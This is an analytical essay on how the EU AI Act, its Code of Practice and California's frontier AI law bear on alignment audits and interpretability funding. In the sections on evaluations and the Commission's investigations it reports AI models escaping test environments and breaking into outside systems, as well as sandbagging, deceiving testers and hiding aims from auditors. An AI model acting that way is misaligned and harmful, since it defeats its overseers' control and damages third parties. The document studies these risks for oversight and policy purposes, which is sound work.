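The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have allowed the European Commission to demand access to these models since 2 August 2026. These rules are the strongest counterexample to the claim that compliance favours explanations written for users. They require the developer of a very capable model to tell a regulator what the model can do and tends to do, even if it has never made a decision about anybody.

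### Two levels of duty

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content, and explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it.

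A software company that builds a letter-writing tool for banks on such a model would receive that explanation. The company might learn from it that the model sometimes invents facts, but would not learn whether a particular letter gives the real reason for a refusal.

*Article 55* adds duties for models with systemic risk, which it defines as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out both these duties and those that apply to all general-purpose models. The amount of computation used in training usually determines whether a model has the additional duties.

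| | Article 53 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models, typically above 10²³ training operations | The most capable of these, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ |
| Main duties | Documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training content | Model evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
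| Open-source models | Exempt from the documentation duties | No exemption |

Adversarial testing means trying to make a model misbehave. A provider can argue that a model above the higher threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The duties have applied since August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

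### Loss of control and model tendencies

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Providers can sign the Code to help demonstrate compliance, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but signing is not conclusive proof. *Article 55, EU AI Act* requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

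Signatories have to assess four risks for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to the Code, its possible causes include misalignment with human intent, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking.

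Signatories also have to consider a model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. The Code's examples include misalignment with human values, disregard for the law, collusion with other AI systems and harmful resistance to having its goals changed. Alignment audits investigate similar tendencies. Neither the GDPR nor the rules on credit notices contain a similar requirement.

However, signatories to the Code decide whether a risk is acceptable by sorting models into tiers. They must define these tiers by capability, but may also include propensities. Suppose a provider's first tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can break into a well-defended company network without help. If good tests show that the model can't do this, the provider can call the risk acceptable without finding out whether the model would try.

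A provider can reasonably argue that a model is safe because it is incapable, as long as that remains true. Once the model can break into networks, the provider has to rely on the model's tendencies, safeguards such as containment, or both. Demand for alignment audits under the Code should therefore grow as models improve, although a provider that trusts its safeguards could still spend most of its money on those.

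### Tests and outside evaluators

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model and run lighter evaluations throughout its life. The full assessment must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. This requirement goes further than bias testing or the duty to disclose foreseeable risks in high-risk systems, because the signatory must look for problems that nobody has named in advance.

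The Code's examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people carry out harmful tasks. They also include "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a problem, like the 56 in AuditBench. Signatories must minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. They must also show that the results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test, which is difficult if the model recognises that it is being tested.

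Evaluators must have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes:

- its activations, the internal activity that interpretability researchers study
- its gradients, which show how small changes would affect its output
- its written reasoning
- the version with the fewest safeguards

They must also have enough time, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

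Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with the same kind of access. A signatory can go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The second exception applies only if the signatory foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise, the new model scores no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the models would materially increase the risk.

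This exception could let a provider skip the outside evaluation that might have found a hidden aim in its model. If a new model secretly favoured its developer's staff, as one AuditBench model did, its benchmark scores would probably not rise, and a provider that had never looked for the aim would not know about it.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model and its written reasoning. The rules for this stage don't mention activations. They protect evaluators from retaliation if they follow the provider's disclosure procedure. A provider can usually delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

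The AI Office is now working out who should do these evaluations. In July 2026, experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposed scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. In embedded evaluation, outsiders have "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. If this became normal, outside researchers could use interpretability tools on models they currently reach only through a chat interface.

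### Does anyone have to look inside the model?

The Safety and Security chapter never uses the word "interpretability", but several provisions concern related work.

| Subject | What the Code provides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | A list of examples, none of which is specific to a model's internals | Interpretability is permitted, since the list is open |
| Accuracy of test results | Readable reasoning that represents the model's "inner workings" can help show that results are accurate | Suggested |
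| Access for evaluators | Activations and gradients | Required where appropriate |
| Safeguards | New methods for making written reasoning transparent | Suggested |
| Sources of risk | Lack of appropriate explainability | Provider has to consider it |

Interpretability research is permitted and in places encouraged, but no provision requires it in every case. A provider can probably comply today with behavioural tests alone, if they are good enough. It could cite AuditBench in its defence, because the tools that most helped that paper's auditing agent did not use the models' internals.

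This could change mainly because the Code repeatedly requires methods that are at least "state of the art". The Code defines best practice as what providers already accept, and the state of the art as the forefront of research beyond it, so a method can count as state of the art before most companies use it. If one developer showed that monitoring a model's internal activity detects deception that behavioural tests miss, the AI Office could ask every other signatory why its evaluations did not include something similar.

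Anthropic runs such monitors but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard, so on current evidence the AI Office would struggle to argue that other companies need them. It would have a better case for requiring them as an additional check on models that recognise when they are being tested. Even then, a provider could respond by making its tests more realistic instead.

The Code is more explicit about written reasoning. A signatory's report to the AI Office must include changes that materially affect the risk landscape, such as a model's chain of thought becoming less legible. The report must also describe the limits of the provider's safeguards, for example if training against bad behaviour makes later instances harder to identify. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had much the same effect. Having to report such problems gives providers a reason to avoid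 them or to develop other ways of monitoring their models.

#### Explaining an incident

Demand for explanations of a model's behaviour may be strongest after something goes wrong. The Code sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the provider learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
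| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report can leave out the cause, but the final one, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, must contain a root cause analysis. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". It in effect explains one event, as a lender's letter to a refused borrower does, but it goes to a regulator and the provider has to investigate the cause.

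If an agent left its test environment and broke into another company's server, logs could show its instructions, the gap in the containment and each command it ran, but not necessarily whether it understood that it had left the test. Methods that read internal activity might help determine that, and Anthropic's interpretability team already investigates incidents of this kind. But the only factors the Code specifically mentions are the inputs and any failure of safeguards, so a provider could probably satisfy the AI Office with good logs.

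### What the Commission can demand

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model either because the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

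*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for every level of access that a provider's own employees have. It lists source code, model weights and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". An expert with this access could run experiments on a model's internal activity, like Anthropic's Dallas test. The Commission can also make a provider stop logging this access, which would prevent the provider from learning which tests the Commission ran.

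The Commission's evaluation powers remove a legal obstacle to independent interpretability research, but they don't supply the researchers or the methods. The Commission can request only access that suits the purpose of its evaluation, so it would first have to decide that studying the model's internals was worthwhile. The powers also don't require companies to develop interpretability methods.

*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose fines for intentional or negligent breaches, including giving it misleading information or refusing access to a model. The provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.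 In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

### The escaped agents and the research exemption

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It soon turned to two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

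Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes some of the questions, which covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and safety practices. The companies could answer all of these questions without explaining the computation behind the models' actions.

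On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies could argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

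The sources' view has some support. Article 55 refers to risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and signatories of the Code agree to assess risks during development, both before and after release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, and Article 55 applies only to providers of models that the Act already covers.

The outcome may therefore depend on which models the companies were testing. The exemption for work before release would be hard to invoke for a model already on the market. The Code treats a version with fewer safeguards or different fine-tuning as the same model, which would weaken an argument that the test version was separate. Tech Policy Press reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent that hacked Hugging Face, so the outcome could differ between them.

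If a model is unreleased, the European Commission might look at how the company has used it, because a model can count as on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. The company's case for exemption seems strong if it used the model only in tests, but would be weaker if staff in the EU were already using it for ordinary work.

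This matters for alignment audits because developers have the most reason to do them before release, when they can still retrain the model or decide not to sell it. Even under the companies' interpretation, a provider must assess a model before putting it on the market. But the duty might never apply to a dangerous model that stayed in internal testing.

### California's narrower law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, deals with internal use more directly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of any such risks from using their models internally.

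The law also requires a developer to tell the state, normally within 15 days, if a model deceives the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This duty applies even if nobody was hurt, but not if the developer set out to provoke the deception in a test. Under the EU Code, by contrast, breaches and harms trigger the reporting deadlines.

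California's law requires less in other respects. Developers have to disclose how much they use outside evaluators but don't have to use any, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Like the EU Code, the law does not require interpretability research. It may discourage some of it, because a developer that gets better at detecting deception will have more incidents to report.

### Who can check a provider's report

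Under the EU rules, a provider's report goes mainly to the AI Office. The public gets a summary if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The report covers the model's capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and must justify the provider's conclusion that the risks are acceptable.

A provider could make that justification persuasive with little research behind it, much as a lender could send a refused borrower a plausible letter. The Code makes this harder by requiring at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Unlike a refused borrower, the AI Office can ask for many more samples, compare the provider's account with reports from outside evaluators, or demand access to the model itself.

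A provider that invents test results risks a large fine. An honest mistake is much harder for the AI Office to catch, such as a report that describes every test accurately but wrongly concludes that the model has no dangerous aims. The AI Office could repeat the behavioural tests and make the same mistake, so it has its own reason to want methods that examine a model's internals. If both the provider and the regulator are wrong, people outside the company may be the first to find out, as Hugging Face did when an AI agent broke into its systems.

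## Who pays for interpretability research, and for what

The EU AI Act lets the AI Office examine a model's internals, but others have to pay for the methods it would use. So far, defence agencies, AI companies, investors and public research funds have done so. If legal duties to explain decisions were steering research towards explanatory letters for applicants, this should show in what these funders ask for and in the reasons researchers give for their work.

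### A military programme for end users

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and began four years of research in 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The field's usual abbreviation, XAI, probably comes from this programme, according to Martens and colleagues.

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, aimed to help people who rely on an AI system's decisions or recommendations. Its examples included an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has recommended investigating certain activity, and an operator who tests a new autonomous system and has to decide how to use it in future missions.

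DARPA started planning its Explainable AI program for military reasons, before the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016. At least some of the field's attention to users therefore has nothing to do with explanation laws, which weakens the claim that compliance pushes research towards users.

DARPA's users also needed to know more than a refused borrower does. The programme was meant to explain individual decisions and to show a system's overall strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in future. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions users might have, including when the system fails and how to correct an error. An alignment audit also examines how a system will behave in future, although DARPA was concerned with ordinary mistakes rather than hidden aims.

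In the call, DARPA suggested several ways to produce explanations. Researchers could design neural networks that learn more understandable features, use simpler models such as lists of rules, or treat any model as a black box and infer an approximate explanation from its inputs and outputs, as LIME does. DARPA also raised the possibility of using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. That could produce convincing but false accounts, even when no regulator requires an explanation.

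A team led by Charles River Analytics received close to $8 million over four years under one DARPA contract, according to Daigle (2017), *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*. DARPA funded several teams, so the whole programme must have cost considerably more.

The teams spent their first 18 months demonstrating methods on problems they chose themselves. DARPA planned another 30 months of comparative tests on common problems. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), participants in the programme describe how hard it was to get people to accept and trust AI. They also found user studies difficult, particularly developing reasonable numerical measures of whether an explanation helped.

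While the programme was still running, *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) described it as largely focused on post-hoc explanations and the reasons for specific decisions. But the programme also funded research on models' internals. One group developed network dissection, which matches activity in the intermediate layers of an image-recognition network with concepts people understand. Researchers at Charles River Analytics studied the causal role of that activity. Although the programme was designed for end users, it helped fund the kind of work that alignment auditors later wanted.

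### Why researchers say they work on explanations

The GDPR's influence on research is easier to assert than to measure. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) lists compliance as one reason for the field and describes the "right to an explanation" as directing both researchers and industry towards explainable AI. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) analysed the keywords of published papers and found a shift towards explainable AI around 2018, the year the GDPR took effect.

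That timing is weak evidence of a legal cause. DARPA funding had started in 2017, LIME and SHAP were already available, and companies were adopting more complicated models. Any of these could have produced the same shift.

No good count seems to exist of how many explainability papers give the GDPR or another law as their motive. Two studies measured something nearby:

- *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) looked at which fields computer scientists cite when they write about explanations. Their citations of legal scholarship were concentrated in fewer papers than their citations of biology.
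- *MAIR* (2021) looked in the opposite direction, at policy documents that cite AI research. It found such citations in 37 of 196 documents.

Counting how often papers mention the GDPR would probably overstate how much research the law caused. A researcher can choose a project for other reasons and then mention the law in the introduction to make the project sound useful.

Interviews are more informative about motives, though they cover few people. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed people in industry and academia who work with explainable language tools. Most of their motives fell under "explain to justify", which includes both building trust and complying with legislation. Trust was a common goal, and compliance also came up. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness. It found that trust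 and ethical considerations were the most prominent motives, and that regulation was also a motive.

These findings show that many people want explanations that justify a model's output to its users, but are weaker evidence that legal requirements create this demand. A company can want its customers' trust without any law requiring it to explain itself, so much of the demand would probably remain if lawmakers repealed every duty to explain.

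AI companies' own safety research has a different stated purpose. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that studies a network's internal computation. The hoped-for benefits it describes are knowing when models have dangerous capabilities, what their goals are and whether they are being deceptive, none of which would help a lender write a letter explaining a credit denial.

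### How often anyone tests an explanation on people

If interpretability research were done to inform users, we would expect researchers to check often whether users understand the results. Two reviews give very different figures for how often researchers check this.

| | *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* | *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) |
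|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 18,254 with explainability keywords | 312 that introduced a method at major conferences, 2014–2020 |
| How reviewers looked for tests | Searched titles and abstracts, then read the 253 matches | Read the main text of every paper |
| Tests with people | 128 papers (0.7%) | 22% of papers |

The lower figure is almost certainly too low, because the search would miss a paper that mentions its user study only in the main text. Even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%, according to the study. But the study's collection also included many papers that may not have introduced a new method. The 22% figure is a better estimate for new methods, at least at leading conferences up to 2020.

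The share of papers that test explanations with users is still low, and the tests were often poor substitutes for real use. Only 23% of the user studies in the 2022 review involved domain experts, or about 16 of the 312 papers. Many of the studies in the other review recruited college students, and some simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable.

Numerical tests without human participants were more common, appearing in 58% of the 312 papers. These tests most often measured how well an explanation agreed with existing knowledge or expectations, which is close to plausibility, and how well it covered the model's output. They measured faithfulness to the model's reasoning less often than either. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked right.

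Martens and colleagues suggest that researchers' own interests arguably drive the field more than users' needs do. The low rate of user testing fits that view and counts against the idea that legal demand has made researchers focus firmly on applicants. However, a weak legal duty might also lead to little user testing. A lender has to send applicants its reasons but doesn't have to show that anyone understood them, so it has little incentive to pay for user studies.

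### The mortgage in Amodei's essay

In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for interpretability mainly on safety grounds, though he also mentions compliance. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI because a deceptive model would hide its deception in conversation. He set Anthropic the goal of developing interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

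In the essay, Amodei also calls opacity a legal obstacle to using AI in mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions. He writes that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries that place a high value on explanations, and that competitors who dislike the idea should invest more in interpretability themselves.

The legal point is somewhat overstated for lending in general, since lenders already use complex models with attribution tools. It applies better to a language model that makes the credit decision itself.

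Amodei did not want governments to require the scans yet, because it was unclear what a law should ask companies to do. He instead recommended rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. So one of the field's main funders expected explanation laws to create customers, but relied on disclosure rules and competition to encourage safety work.

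VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* shows how easy it is to confuse the two purposes. Its example is a hypothetical bank that uses a language model to detect fraud, and it suggests that interpretability could explain a denied loan application as the law requires. But if the model only checks for fraud and the bank refused the loan because of the applicant's income, explaining the model's output would not explain the refusal.

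The essay is good evidence of a commercial plan but weak evidence of demand. Anthropic's interpretability team announced priorities in December 2026 that centre on misalignment, so the company's spending on the team looks like spending on safety, even if it eventually brings in income.

### What two interpretability companies sell

Guide Labs comes closest to selling interpretability to lenders. It trains language models that are meant to be interpretable from the start, and Dataconomy reports that the company presents finance, including evaluating loan applications, as one use. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) says the model can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

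The company's first product based on that model offered less. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a chat tool that shows the concepts behind each passage and the training text most similar to it. Guide Labs launched it in June by invitation only. The tool could not yet link an answer to the most relevant parts of the input, which Guide Labs listed as a coming feature.

A lender would need that missing feature most, because an adverse action notice must state which facts about the applicant counted against them. If the invented applicant learned only that the model used a concept such as "financial risk", they still would not know whether their card utilisation or their inquiries caused the refusal. The training passages are also weaker evidence than they may appear, because a passage can resemble the output without having influenced it.

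The product demonstration has a similar gap. Clarity's model described a computer scientist in male terms, then in gender-neutral terms after the user suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns". Plant and Guo conclude that users can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring, but a model can write neutral prose and still rank women lower. An employer would learn more by submitting the same application twice with only the applicant's sex changed.

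Guide Labs' published research has little to do with notices. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability improved together as the models grew, which challenges the assumption that interpretability always reduces performance. Other work on Guide Labs' site covers faster text generation and editing cell data.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) deals more directly with safety. It takes a harmful output, such as instructions for an explosive device, identifies the concepts and training documents behind it, and suppresses the concepts. Guide Labs calls the first stage an audit, but because it starts from harm that somebody has already noticed, it is closer to investigating an incident than to looking for an unknown aim.

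Goodfire, which makes tools for understanding and changing AI models, has raised far more than DARPA paid the Charles River team. It raised $50 million in its first large round from investors including Anthropic, according to *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire announced another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

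The second announcement lists the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners, but mentions no lender or explanation law. Goodfire promises customers better control over how they train models, ways to monitor models in use, and scientific discoveries. It reports halving one language model's hallucinations, and finding a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model's internals. In June 2026 it also published research on detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested. Such recognition is a direct problem for alignment audits.

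The $200 million from these two rounds is investment rather than sales revenue, so it shows only that investors expect somebody to pay for interpretability. Goodfire's own account suggests that they are mostly thinking of better models and new science. Explanation duties may be one reason some customers buy, but Goodfire does not use them to attract investors.

### Public money with a safety purpose

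Governments have also begun to support interpretability for reasons of safety and security. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a new programme, led by DARPA, on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attacks. The plan argued that poorly understood models are hard to trust in defence and other uses where lives are at stake. Its argument did not rest on the need to explain credit refusals to borrowers.

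The plan listed recommendations and did not set a budget for this one. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund backed by other governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic. Interpretability is one of several subjects the fund can support, so the total doesn't show how much goes to interpretability.

Both initiatives are evidence against the idea that compliance determines what gets funded. They also show why funding amounts labelled "interpretability" are hard to compare, since one grant might pay for a detailed study of a small network and another for a practical monitor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how even researchers motivated by safety have diverging priorities and have not settled what a successful result would look like.

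### Spillover or displacement

If demand from lenders became a large source of income, it could help alignment audits, provided the money funded methods, tools and staff that auditors could reuse. DARPA's programme provides some evidence for this, since money intended to help end users also paid for studies of networks' internals. Guide Labs provides some too, since it uses the same model to offer explanations to businesses and to investigate harmful outputs.

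People and tests can also move between the two kinds of work. Julius Adebayo, who now runs Guide Labs, helped introduce a simple check on explanation methods, which scrambles a model's learned weights and produces the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the model learned. A lender could use this check on the explanation tool behind its letters, and an auditor on a tool that reads a language model's internal activity.

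Much of what a lender buys would not help researchers understand language models. Software that ranks utilisation, credit history and inquiries for the invented scorecard would not help explain why a language model sabotages a task. Spending on explanations is most likely to benefit that research when the customer uses a large language model and insists on proof that the explanation is faithful. Lenders can usually avoid this by choosing a simpler model.

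The same customers would displace audit work if they drew money and talent away from it. For example, a company might have ten researchers working on alignment audits when a bank pays it to explain loan decisions. The company hires five new people for the bank project and moves two of the original ten across to lead them. To make up for the two researchers' lost time, at least two sevenths (about 29%) of the seven-person project's work would have to be equally useful for audits. If the company had staffed the project with only new hires, any work that audits could reuse would have been a gain.

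The share would probably be well below 29% for a project that only improves the wording of letters, and could be well above 29% for one that traces a language model's decisions through its internals. The number of people who move matters just as much. Experienced interpretability researchers are scarce, and a company can hire graduates for a bank's project faster than it can train replacements for the people who lead it.

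There is little direct evidence of displacement. The focus on justification in the interviews and the frequent measurement of plausibility are consistent with it, but they don't show that anyone would otherwise have worked on audits. A statistician who compares attribution methods for credit models may have no interest in language models. Goodfire's chief scientist used to lead a research team at Google DeepMind, which shows that companies compete for the same people, but Goodfire also publishes work that auditors can use.

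Companies could also cause a political form of displacement by exaggerating what interpretability has achieved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) credits industry with significantly advancing the field, but reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the field's progress to lobby against AI regulation. In 2023 the firm claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The paper calls this claim false and the actual progress modest. If lawmakers accepted such a claim, they would have less reason to fund audits or require access for auditors.

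The funding figures don't strongly support either account. They show that DARPA wanted to help military users, that Goodfire's investors put $200 million into a company that doesn't advertise a focus on lending, and that two governments named safety or security as a reason to support the field. The figures don't show how researchers divide their time or what they would do without the money. For the companies discussed here, explanation laws are at most one of several sources of demand. This limits how much compliance money could help audits and how much talent it could draw away from them.
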